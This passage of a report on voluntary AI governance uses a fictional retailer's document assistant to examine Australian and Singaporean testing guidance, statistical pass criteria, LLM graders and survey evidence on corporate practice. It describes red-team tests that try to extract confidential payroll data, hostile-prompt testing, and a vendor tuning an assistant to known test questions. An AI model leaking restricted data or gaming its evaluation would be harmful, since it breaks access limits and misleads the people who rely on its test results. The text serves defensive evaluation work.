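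The department's example of a refusal involves that kind of tool. EcoRetail, another fictional company, considers using facial recognition to catch shoplifters. The vendor advertises 99% accuracy, which means about three mistaken identifications a day among 300 visitors. Staff discover that accuracy drops to 95% for some racial groups, and the vendor cannot explain where its data came from or how it reduces bias. EcoRetail decides not to buy. NewCo could also decline to buy, which for a company with 50 staff is probably a stronger option than trying to negotiate special terms with a large supplier.

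### What the guidance settles

A company that follows the guidance will have a named owner for its system, a list of risks, a test report and a way to stop the system. These are worth having, and in the scenario where NewCo ignored the standard, it launched its first chatbot without them. The guidance still leaves NewCo to make most of the decisions that determine whether staff get correct answers.

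| Practice | What the guidance settles | What NewCo has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accountability | Someone answers for each system, with enough authority and training | Who that is, who looks after the documents, and whether NewCo is also a developer |
| Affected people | NewCo assesses the effects on them and gives them a way to complain | Which uses to forbid, and how to find errors nobody complains about |
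| Risk | NewCo assesses each use, applies controls and reassesses | What can go wrong in a RAG system, and how much risk to accept |
| Disclosure | NewCo keeps a register and tells people about its use of AI | Whether customers need to know about a tool that only staff see |
| Testing | NewCo sets criteria, tests before release and monitors afterwards | Every pass mark, the test questions and how independent the reviewer must be |
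| Human control | A trained person can step in, and work can continue without the system | Which answers a person must check, and how carefully |

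## Testing the assistant against a standard

In guardrail 4, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources tells organisations to test against acceptance criteria, but it gives numerical criteria in only one of its four worked examples. In that example, ManufaxCo, another invented company, builds a system that monitors warehouse video for spills, obstructions and people in unsafe areas, and raises an alarm when it detects one.

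ManufaxCo sets two main limits. Recall, the share of real hazards that the system detects, must be above 0.9. The false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, must be below 0.3. Suppose 100 hazards occur and the system detects 93 of them, but also raises 31 false alarms. Recall is 93/100 = 0.93. The false discovery rate is 31/(93 + 31) = 0.25, so the system meets both limits.

Real hazards are rare, so ManufaxCo stages hazards to measure recall. It counts false alarms during a small pilot under full human oversight. The system fails the first test because it raises too many false alarms, which the developers trace to lighting, camera angles and wall colours that differ from those in the training data. They get new data and test again. After the rollout, the warehouses bring in new machinery. The system misses hazards it has not encountered before, and staff report several near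 misses, so the developers update and retest it.

This is a useful model for other deployers, but it has two gaps. First, the department does not specify how many hazards to stage. If ManufaxCo staged 20 and the system detected 19, recall would be 0.95, but a system with a true recall of 0.77 could plausibly get the same result by luck. Second, the false discovery rate also depends on how many hazards the warehouse has. With half as many hazards and the same 31 false alarms, the rate would rise to about 0.40 and the same software would fail.

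### What NewCo should count

NewCo's staff assistant needs different measures. The head of customer service collects real questions from staff and records the correct answer to each, along with the passage that contains it. She adds questions that the documents cannot answer, and some attempts to reach confidential files. NewCo sets its limits before anyone runs the test. The figures here are illustrative.

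| Measure | Calculation | NewCo's limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right passage found | Searches that return the passage with the answer ÷ questions the documents can answer | At least 90% |
| Unsupported answers | Answers with at least one claim that the retrieved passages do not support ÷ all answers | Below 5% |
| Rightly declines | Questions declined ÷ questions the documents cannot answer | At least 90% |
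| Wrongly declines | Questions declined ÷ questions the documents can answer | At most 10% |
| Forbidden files | Answers that reveal something from a file the user may not open ÷ attempts to get it | None |

Most of these measures appear in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA suggests that the search prioritize finding all the relevant passages, because models are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant ones.

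Test scores depend heavily on whether they count answers or individual claims. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses the share of answers that contain unsupported claims, as NewCo does. IMDA also describes scores based on the share of individual claims that have support. Suppose 300 answers contain five claims each, and 12 of the answers include one unsupported claim. NewCo would report that 4% of answers failed, while a vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.2% of claims had support.

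A supported answer can still be wrong, for example if it faithfully repeats last year's returns policy. NewCo therefore also compares the answers with the correct ones. For long answers, IMDA recommends splitting the text into separate claims, then checking what share of them is correct and what share of the necessary information is included. The GOV.UK Chat team also scores groundedness, factual accuracy and completeness separately, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat*. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) explains that many of the answers the team counts as inaccurate are incomplete because the assistant deals with only some parts of a question.

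NewCo needs to measure how often the assistant declines questions its documents don't cover and how often it declines questions they do cover. With only the first measure, an assistant that declined every question would get a perfect score. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency, can help with the first measure. It builds questions from an organisation's documents, then removes the relevant information and checks whether the model still tries to answer.

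NewCo protects forbidden files with what IMDA calls a hard gate, a limit that allows no failures. To test it, NewCo puts an invented phrase in a payroll memo, logs in as a shop assistant and asks the AI assistant for the phrase in many ways. Passing this test proves only that the requests NewCo tried did not work. IMDA generally treats leaks from internal tools as a smaller risk but still advises simple tests.

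### How many questions are enough

NewCo asks the assistant 300 questions and finds 12 unsupported answers. That is 4%, which is under the 5% limit, so the assistant seems to pass. But another 300 questions might have produced 9 unsupported answers or 17, and 17 would be over the limit.

The Wilson interval is a standard way of working out which true rates are compatible with a sample. If *p* is the rate in the sample and *n* the number of questions, the ends of the 95% interval are the two values of *r* that satisfy

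|*p* − *r*| = 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.04 and *n* = 300, the bounds of the interval are about 2.3% and 6.9%. The true rate could easily be above the 5% limit, so NewCo has not shown that the assistant meets it. At 2,000 questions a month, a rate of 4% means 80 unsupported answers, with an interval from about 46 to 137.

Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about the same test. One might pass the assistant because 4% is below 5%, while the other might fail it because the whole interval is not below 5%. Both would be following guardrail 4, because the department does not specify which comparison to make. NewCo can prevent this by writing a fuller criterion before the test: "On 300 questions drawn at random from the last three months' use, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for unsupported answers must be below 5%." To pass, the assistant could give at most 7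 unsupported answers. If 4% of the sampled answers were still unsupported, it would need a sample of about 1,825 questions to pass, nearly as many as NewCo's staff ask in a month.

Rare failures need large samples too, even when none turn up. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* questions would be 0.99^*n*, which falls to 5% at about 300 questions. So 300 attempts to extract payroll data, all unsuccessful, are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed. (This test puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, so it is slightly more lenient than the Wilson interval.)

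IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of that size are good for finding faults but too small to show that the failure rate is low. After 50 questions without a failure, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 questions, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA gives in a footnote. With 10,000, the chance of seeing even one failure would be only 63%.

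All these calculations assume that the questions are independent and typical of real use. If NewCo writes ten versions of each of 30 questions, it has tested 30 topics, not 300. Repeating a question is useful for checking whether the assistant is consistent, but it does not broaden the sample.

The average can also hide a fault concentrated in one topic. If 8 of the 12 unsupported answers came from the 30 questions about refurbished goods, more than a quarter of the answers on that topic would be unsupported. IMDA advises breaking results down by topic and reading the failed answers, since an application that is right 99% of the time may be dangerous in the other 1%.

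### When a model does the grading

A person might take 15 hours to check 300 answers against their sources, at three minutes per answer. Many testers use a second LLM as the grader, which is much cheaper but also makes mistakes.

NewCo can correct for those mistakes if it knows how common they are. Suppose the grader flags 6% of answers as unsupported. Staff check a sample by hand and find that it catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. If the true rate is *r*, then

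0.06 = 0.90 × *r* + 0.03 × (1 − *r*)

which gives *r* = (0.06 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or about 3.4%. The grader flagged 18 of the 300 answers, of which about nine were bad and nine were fine. It also missed one bad answer.

The result depends heavily on the 3% false-alarm rate. If the grader wrongly flags only 1% of good answers, the true rate of bad answers is 5.6%, which is over NewCo's limit. If NewCo had estimated the 3% from 100 good answers, its Wilson interval would run from 1.0% to 8.5%. At 8.5%, false alarms alone would account for every flag. A small hand-checked sample therefore adds a lot of uncertainty, and when bad answers are rare, NewCo should spend most of its checking time on good ones.

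Graders can disagree widely about the same answers. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested software that rewrites unsupported claims. When three models graded the same set of answers, the share labelled as hallucinated fell by 28 percentage points with a Qwen model, 21 points with Llama and 1.5 points with Gemma. NewCo can therefore learn very little from a large improvement reported by a vendor that doesn't name its grader.

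Some grading errors are simple to fix. In *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025), the automated grader did not count "the provided excerpt does not contain" as declining to answer. A person reading a few dozen results would notice the mistake.

An outsider can check NewCo's 3.4% figure only if the company keeps the questions, a note of how it chose them, the retrieved passages, the answers, the model version, the date of the index, the grader's instructions and the hand-checked sample. The company should also record when it set each limit. IMDA allows organisations to raise or lower a limit after testing, but wants them to document the evidence so that nobody loosens a limit just to pass.

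### Singapore's testing programme

Singapore has done more than most countries to develop ways to test finished applications. In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the application had to be live or about to go live, the tester had to come from outside the organisation, and the pair had to test the application itself rather than the underlying model or related paperwork. The foundation reports that the pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places.

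Three of the case studies give an idea of the work involved:

- The health-technology agency Synapxe had a RAG chatbot that answers the public's health questions. Its tester, AIDX, used about 500 standard test cases and 700 hostile prompts, and scored each response on a five-point safety scale. AIDX found that computer-generated questions were not enough and that the test had to include realistic user behaviour.
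- Tookitaki sells an assistant that summarises suspected money-laundering cases. The testing firm Resaro checked 400 samples in English and Mandarin, 100 of them with deliberate errors such as missing values, and measured what share of the facts in each summary was correct.
- CheckMate is a volunteer service that checks suspicious messages on WhatsApp. Advai, a British firm, started with public sets of attack prompts but needed 386 prompts written by people to find weaknesses specific to the service.

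IMDA advises testers to use automated graders to supplement expert human judgement, not to replace it. This is awkward for a company like NewCo, which hopes to automate most of the work, but its support staff know the returns policy and can serve as the experts.

IMDA based the Starter Kit on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. Version 1.0, from January 2026, covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. IMDA rejects a single pass mark for all applications, because a medical tool needs to be more accurate than a customer-enquiry tool. It recommends hard gates for severe or illegal outcomes and comparisons for the rest, such as with the previous version, similar products or people doing the same job. The closest thing to a general pass mark is in Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, which has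 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses. Agencies can change that default, and a single failure on a high-stakes topic triggers an investigation whatever the overall score.

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). One of them was a retail chatbot that answers only from approved company FAQs, which is close to what NewCo has. According to the OECD, the sandbox's tests last up to three months and end in a published case study, but don't give regulatory approval.

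These publications are more useful for their methods than for their results. Resaro intended *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* from the start as a reference for other testers. It describes how the firm tested a RAG search assistant at Singapore Airlines. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research*, on a question-answering system for Singapore's lawyers, explains that small changes in a question's wording can change the correct answer, and that testers have to judge support, citations and completeness together. The summary gives no scores, so a lawyer cannot tell from it how often the system is wrong.

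*AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, describes a 12-month accreditation for testing firms, based partly on how well their methods match the Starter Kit. The foundation expected to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026. It warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that a test does not cover later changes to the system.

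### Error rates of tools in use

NewCo could base its 5% limit on published results. The best-known figures are from a Stanford study of legal research tools, which search case law and write an answer from what they find. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025) reports that the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, although the companies had advertised them as avoiding the problem. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions correctly and hallucinated on 17%, while Westlaw's tool answered 42% correctly and hallucinated on 33%.

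Those results come from a 2024 study. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI* notes that the study did not cover the products both companies released in 2025.

*VLAIR* (2025), a newer test of legal research by Vals AI, found much better performance. Law firms supplied about 200 questions with reference answers, and lawyers and librarians graded the responses without knowing which came from a machine. Three legal products and ChatGPT scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. They also beat a group of practising lawyers, who could use any research tool except generative AI. Scores across the participants averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's did not fall.

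The results may make the industry look better than it is, because vendors could withdraw before publication and those that had signed up for legal research in an earlier round chose not to take part. However, Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025, and later models are considerably better.

Evidence from tools in everyday use is more limited. *K-FinHallu* (2026) describes a field test of a RAG service at a Korean financial company, where human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers for errors of any kind. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. *K-FinHallu* applies that proportion to all the flagged answers and estimates that 21.9% of the total were hallucinations. This assumes that the uninspected flagged answers resembled the inspected ones. The rate would be 9.9% if none of the uninspected flagged answers were hallucinations and 33.1% if all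 of them were.

*EvidenT* (2026) reports a one-month pilot of a company assistant with 55 users in support, operations, compliance and product management. The users liked its fluency but often found wrong citations, references they could not trace and unsupported claims. NewCo should expect the same problems, but the paper gives no rate that NewCo could compare with its own.

An overall score may not hold for a particular subject. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British charity initiative, put common tax questions to GOV.UK Chat and got mixed results, which it describes in *New GOV.UK chatbot*. The magazine Tax Adviser reports that the assistant was less reliable in this small test than the government's 90% figure suggests. The assistant began by saying no when asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension would have to repay a winter fuel payment, but the answer depends on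 the person's total taxable income. It later pointed to the right guidance, but a reader who stopped at the first sentence would miss it.

Tax and case law are harder than returns policies, and each study counted something different, so NewCo can't take its error limit from these figures. Its own staff are a better benchmark. If they answer the same questions using only the shared folders and get 8% wrong, an assistant that gets 4% wrong is an improvement, provided its mistakes are no more serious.

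### Testing again after a change

NewCo's 300 results apply to one model and one set of documents. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change, such as a new model, new standing instructions or a redesigned search, and running a smaller selection of them at regular intervals.

Using the same questions makes a decline much easier to detect. Suppose the vendor replaces the model and unsupported answers rise from 12 to 20. Comparing the results question by question can reveal a decline even though the two Wilson intervals, 2.3% to 6.9% and 4.4% to 10.1%, overlap. Say 10 answers got worse, 2 got better and the rest stayed the same. If the new model were no worse than the old one, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and 10 or more of the 12 would be for the worse only about 2% of the time. This result gives NewCo good reason to ask for the old model back.

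When the documents change, the answer key has to change too. If NewCo extends its returns period from 30 days to 45 and forgets to update the key, the test will mark 45 days as wrong and still accept 30. The owner of each document collection should update the test along with the documents. After a small edit, NewCo can run the questions on that subject plus a random selection of others, in case the search now returns the new text in place of a better passage.

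A fixed set of questions also becomes less useful over time, because customers start asking about new products and a vendor that has seen the questions can tune the assistant to them. NewCo could replace a fifth of the set every quarter with recent questions from the log, and keep some of the questions hidden from the vendor.

### Thresholds in binding rules

Binding rules are rarely more exact than voluntary standards. The EU's AI Act leaves providers of high-risk systems to choose their own thresholds, and the European standards that might supply figures are unfinished. IMDA says a regulation could require, for example, 95% accuracy in fraud detection, but it does not cite a regulation that sets such a threshold. The AI Act also gives regulators the power to demand a provider's test records. Under a voluntary standard, nobody has that power unless a contract grants it.

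International standards may soon make testing methods more uniform. In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI with standard question sets and simulated attacks. According to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the standard is meant to make results reproducible and comparable. That would help NewCo compare two vendors, but NewCo would still have to choose its own pass mark.

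The Chinese technical standard for public chatbots sets the clearest threshold, a 90% pass mark on a sample of at least 1,000 questions. Two testers who used the same questions and agreed on what is acceptable would therefore reach the same verdict. But the pass mark applies only to the sample, so a service whose true rate of acceptable answers was 89% would pass a 1,000-question test about one time in six.

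## Whether voluntary frameworks have changed practice in AI

A voluntary framework changes practice when an organisation does something it would not have done without the framework, which is hard to establish from outside. For example, NewCo might test its assistant on 300 questions because guardrail 4 recommends testing, or because its first chatbot caused trouble and the managing director wants to avoid a repeat. The standard would have changed NewCo's practice only in the first case.

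Surveys and company reports often run four different things together.

| What researchers can measure | What it would look like at NewCo | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption | The managing director signs a policy to follow the guidance | Whether anyone works differently |
| Disclosure | NewCo publishes a summary of its tests | Whether the tests affected the release |
| Conduct | NewCo holds back a version that fails | Whether the answers get better |
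| Outcome | Fewer customers hear something wrong | Whether the framework was the reason |

To show that a framework improved outcomes, researchers need to compare companies that adopted it with similar companies that did not. Suppose adopters cut their assistants' wrong answers from 8% to 5% in a year, while the other companies went from 8% to 6% because models improved across the industry. The framework would then account for at most one of the three percentage points, and perhaps none, since companies that volunteer may be more careful anyway. Research on AI frameworks has mostly measured adoption and disclosure rather than outcomes.

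### The White House commitments of 2023

The most thorough study of a voluntary AI framework covers eight commitments made by AI developers. The Biden White House persuaded 15 companies to sign them in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society and work on its greatest challenges.

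Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each of the 16 companies' own publications through the end of 2024 for evidence. Two team members separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9% in one place, but its scores for individual companies fit 17%.)

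A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have kept a promise without leaving evidence. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public.

High scores can also mislead. Eight of the companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, although they make no models that produce either. Without those points, the overall average falls to about 50%. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, but the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores therefore measure disclosure, and are weak evidence of how companies behave and even weaker evidence of outcomes.

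Wang and colleagues' study can't establish that the commitments changed what companies do, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that never signed. One of its searches covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, so it could include work done up to six months before the first companies signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies report what their models can do, but this reporting also helps them advertise the models.

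Vague wording was part of the problem. A promise to "empower" trust and safety teams can mean almost anything, and only Google and Inflection received credit for it. The White House also asked for protection of model weights from companies that mostly do not develop models. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are precise, suited to the company's place in the supply chain, and open to public verification. Australia's guardrails are better at matching commitments to a company's place in the supply chain than at wording them precisely.

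### What Australian deployers say they do

Retailers publish far less about their AI than OpenAI does, so researchers have to ask them about it. The main Australian source is the Responsible AI Index, a survey by the research firm Fifth Quadrant. The National AI Centre, which also writes Australia's voluntary AI guidance, paid for the 2024 and 2025 editions.

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) is based on a 15-minute online questionnaire answered by 413 people with a say in their organisation's AI strategy. They came from a commercial panel and worked in organisations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing AI. On average, 78% agreed with statements that their organisation lived up to Australia's AI Ethics Principles, but only 29% reported the practices that Fifth Quadrant chose to represent those principles. For example, 79% agreed that their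 leadership was accountable for its AI systems, while 27% had clearly designated roles for responsible use.

The 49-point gap is probably too large, because it depends on how the firm paired statements with practices. For privacy, the firm compared the 84% who agreed that their systems complied with the relevant rules with the 31% who report security vulnerabilities in AI systems. A company that has found no vulnerabilities has nothing to report and can still comply with privacy law.

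Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed 418 people from the same kind of panel and made the comparison for each guardrail. The middle column below gives the share who rated their organisation's performance at least 8 out of 10.

| Subject | Confident | Report a related practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accountability | 51% | 25% have clearly designated roles |
| Risk management | 51% | 30% have assessed their systems' impacts |
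| Testing | 54% | 34% test regularly and rigorously |
| Monitoring | 56% | 31% have continuing audits |
| Human oversight | 58% | 23% have specific oversight and control measures |
| Telling people about AI | 54% | 41% have informed staff, customers or others |
| Ways to challenge decisions | 57% | 30% offer recourse to people whom a system harms |
| Records | 52% | 49% document how they developed their AI |

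Human oversight has the widest gap, at 35 points. But the practice in that row concerns systems that learn or act autonomously, and a simple document assistant may not need it. Measured by a more ordinary practice, giving a person a way to intervene in the system's decisions, which 37% of organisations had done, the gap is 21 points. Fifth Quadrant also reports a gap of 33 points for testing and monitoring combined, though its figures give about 23.

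About two-thirds of the organisations used systems from outside vendors, but only 21% had assessed a vendor's claims about performance. This is the most important finding for deployers, and it does not depend on anyone's confidence.

All of this is self-reported. One respondent who ticks "rigorous testing" may mean 2,000 questions with a hand-checked sample, while another may mean an afternoon of trying things out. In a large organisation, the respondent may also not know everything colleagues do, so the answers can understate actual practice as well as overstate it.

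### Before and after the Australian standard

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard appeared in September 2024, between the two surveys, so they allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The average index score went from 44 out of 100 to 43.

That score is a poor measure of practice. The index gives two points for a practice in place and one for a planned practice. A company that had planned every practice but adopted none would score 50, which would put it in the second-highest of four groups, "Implementing". The questionnaire also grew from 38 practices to 45. Individual practices that appear in both years are a better guide.

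| Practice | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI risk or governance committee | 26% | 33% |
| Best-practice guidelines | 31% | 36% |
| Impact assessments | 26% | 30% |
| Rigorous testing and validation | 31% | 34% |
| Continuing audits of performance | 31% | 31% |
| Clearly designated roles | 27% | 25% |
| Safety risk assessments | 37% | 33% |
| Informing staff, customers and others about AI | 46% | 41% |

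The panel is not a random sample of organisations, but even if it were, a change of less than about six points could easily be chance with samples of this size. Only the rise in committees is larger. Even if nothing had really changed, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the eight comparisons would show a change that large.

The flat result does not prove that the standard failed, because firms had had it for only seven months and many respondents had started using AI recently. Among organisations already using AI, the share with less than four years' experience rose from 69% to 79%, and in 2025 these newer users scored 42 on average, compared with 54 for the rest. If the mix of newer and more experienced users had stayed the same as in 2024, the 2025 score would have been about a point higher. The two surveys can at most rule out a large and immediate effect.

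Fifth Quadrant also reports that 95% of organisations with AI standards or guidelines have an AI strategy, compared with 83% of those without, and concludes that standards create "strategic clarity". However, the group without standards contains only 26 organisations, and it is just as likely that companies with a strategy seek out a standard.

A follow-up, Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, covers nearly 250 organisations that chose to fill in an online version of the index. Their average score was 44, which the firm takes as a sign that the figure is representative of the country. Despite the similar averages, more of the volunteers were at the extremes, with 31% in the lowest group and 21% in the highest, compared with 17% and 12% of the 2025 panel.

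Some 53% of the volunteers had engaged their leadership on responsible AI and 45% had a governance committee, but only 20% had robust processes to detect new problems after launch, and 21% offered recourse to members of the public. NewCo's log of faulty answers would put it ahead of most of them. If frameworks are having an effect here, it is mostly on leadership engagement and governance committees so far.

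These organisations rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10, which Fifth Quadrant considers close to their measured score, while the 2025 panel rated itself 7.4 on a similar question. Some of the overconfidence in the main surveys may therefore come from who answers them, since people who seek out a self-assessment probably already have doubts.

### Counting certificates

In the 2025 survey, roughly a third of respondents, or about 140 organisations, said that they had ISO's AI management-system standard in place. Hardly any can have meant that they were certified, because ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the number of certified organisations worldwide at fewer than 500 in early 2026. *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), by NovelVista, which sells training for the standard's auditors, gives roughly 350 by the middle of the year, citing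 unnamed "industry compilations". The Australian respondents may have adopted parts of the standard, which anyone who buys it can do, or selected it in the survey because they recognised the name.

There is no official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and ISO's survey of certificates for 2024 does not cover the standard. The survey found 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the much older standard on information security, according to Global STD (2025). *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for LLM applications, calls the evidence on adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 thin, because accredited certification, in which the certifiers are also checked, began only in 2024 and 2025. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* that the joint accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had approved four certifiers for the standard by September 2026.

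Buyers cannot easily check a supplier's claim to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) reports that the main international database does not let users list certificates by certifier. The British accreditor's public register did not mention the standard nine months after the certifier BSI announced that the accreditor had approved it to certify suppliers. Certifiers sold certificates for about 19 months before the rules for judging certifiers came out in July 2025. Tesseract Academy sells audits of such claims, so it gains if they look doubtful, but its searches are specific enough for others to repeat. It advises buyers to ask for the certificate number, the certifier's accreditation and the list of controls that the supplier left out.

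A certificate is still better evidence than a survey answer, because an outsider has looked at the company's procedures. The Washington think tank CEPA lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certified companies. These companies had large compliance departments long before the standard existed, so they probably had to change less than most to pass. To learn how certification changes a company's practices, a researcher would need to know what the company did before it applied.

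### An experiment with a code of ethics

Random assignment makes it possible to test whether a code of ethics causes a change in decisions, and one experiment used it with software developers before LLM applications became common. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 students and 105 professionals for *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional society whose code is meant to guide decisions like the ones in the study.

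Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was its backbone, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then chose one of two actions or "unsure" in 11 situations involving issues such as collecting user data, poor-quality code and honesty with a customer.

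Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any of the 11 situations. One situation was based on Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions only when it detected a test. Twenty-one of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would write software to cheat the test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

In the experiment, 43% of the people who read the code cheated, against 38% of those who did not. The groups were small, so the margin of error on the difference is about 19 points, and the code could have cut cheating by as much as 13 points or increased it by as much as 24. The experiment gives no reason to think that reading a code has a large effect, but it does not rule out a moderate one. McNamara and colleagues also cite six earlier studies, in other fields, in which people with a code made fewer unethical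 decisions, and two that found no significant effect.

The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested only what the ACM's text adds to that reminder, which may be very little. Participants reported what they would do, without pressure from a manager or a deadline.

The same study also had a more encouraging result. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had chosen to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had. The researchers did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, so the students who followed the news may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a story about what happened to another company could teach NewCo's staff more than a page of principles.

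The result of the ACM experiment applies better to Australia's eight ethics principles than to the 2024 standard. If NewCo's head of customer service must sign a test report before release, nobody there has to be persuaded by guardrail 4. The experiment did not examine whether companies introduce such a step because a framework recommends it.

### Promises that companies revise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Four more companies signed later. The independent evaluator METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, which leaves eight of the 20 signatories without one.

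Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own in September 2023, saying it would pause training if its safety measures were not ready for a more capable model. It removed this unilateral commitment in February 2026. The company argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It also said that one company could not achieve some of the strongest measures alone. It promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk instead.

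The argument resembles the earlier two-firm example, in which a firm that tests alone loses out. Anthropic may well be right about its incentives, but it could have reasoned the same way in 2023, and a promise to pause is of little use if it lapses when pausing becomes expensive. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise. To its credit, the company announced the revision and gave its reasons.

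Disclosure has also declined. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on 100 indicators of openness, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall comes from a harder test, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and companies.

Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Rost describes these voluntary commitments as the weakest design of the six and the one in operation for the most capable systems, but acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement.

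### Practices that spread before a law required them

The published safety frameworks are also the best evidence that voluntary commitments have changed practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued theirs before the Seoul summit, when no law required it, so the Seoul commitments cannot have caused those three. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, which is hard to explain except by the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. California's law requiring large developers to publish such frameworks took effect only in January 2026.

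The White House study contains other examples. The eight signatories whose models produce audio or images averaged 84% on marking that content. Six of the eight sit on the steering committee of an industry coalition that writes a technical standard for recording where content came from. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let a US government institute test their models. No statute required these steps, though many of them might have happened without the White House's involvement.

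If a company broke one of these promises, it would be easy to notice, because the companies are few and famous, they promised a public document or a signed agreement, and in the Seoul case there was a deadline. Most deployers' promises lack these features.

On present evidence, voluntary commitments have changed what some large developers publish, at least for a time. The evidence that they have made those companies' models safer is much weaker, and the evidence that they have changed what ordinary deployers do is weaker still. Australian organisations report more governance committees than they did in 2024, perhaps because of the standard, but the surveys do not measure whether these organisations' assistants give fewer wrong answers.

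The National AI Centre could test fairly cheaply whether the guidance changes practice. It could invite 200 small firms to apply for hands-on help with the guidance, give that help to a randomly chosen half in the first year, and put test questions to every firm's AI assistant at the end of that year.

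## What voluntary programmes achieved in older industries

American chemical plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. Some of their owners joined a voluntary environmental programme and others did not, so researchers can compare how quickly plants in the programme cleaned up with how quickly similar plants outside it did. Studies of AI frameworks lack this kind of comparison. Chemical plants have little in common with shops that use chatbots, but in both cases it is uncertain whether a firm will keep a promise that outsiders find hard to check.

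### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It has ten principles and originally had six codes, with over 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, process safety and relations with neighbours.

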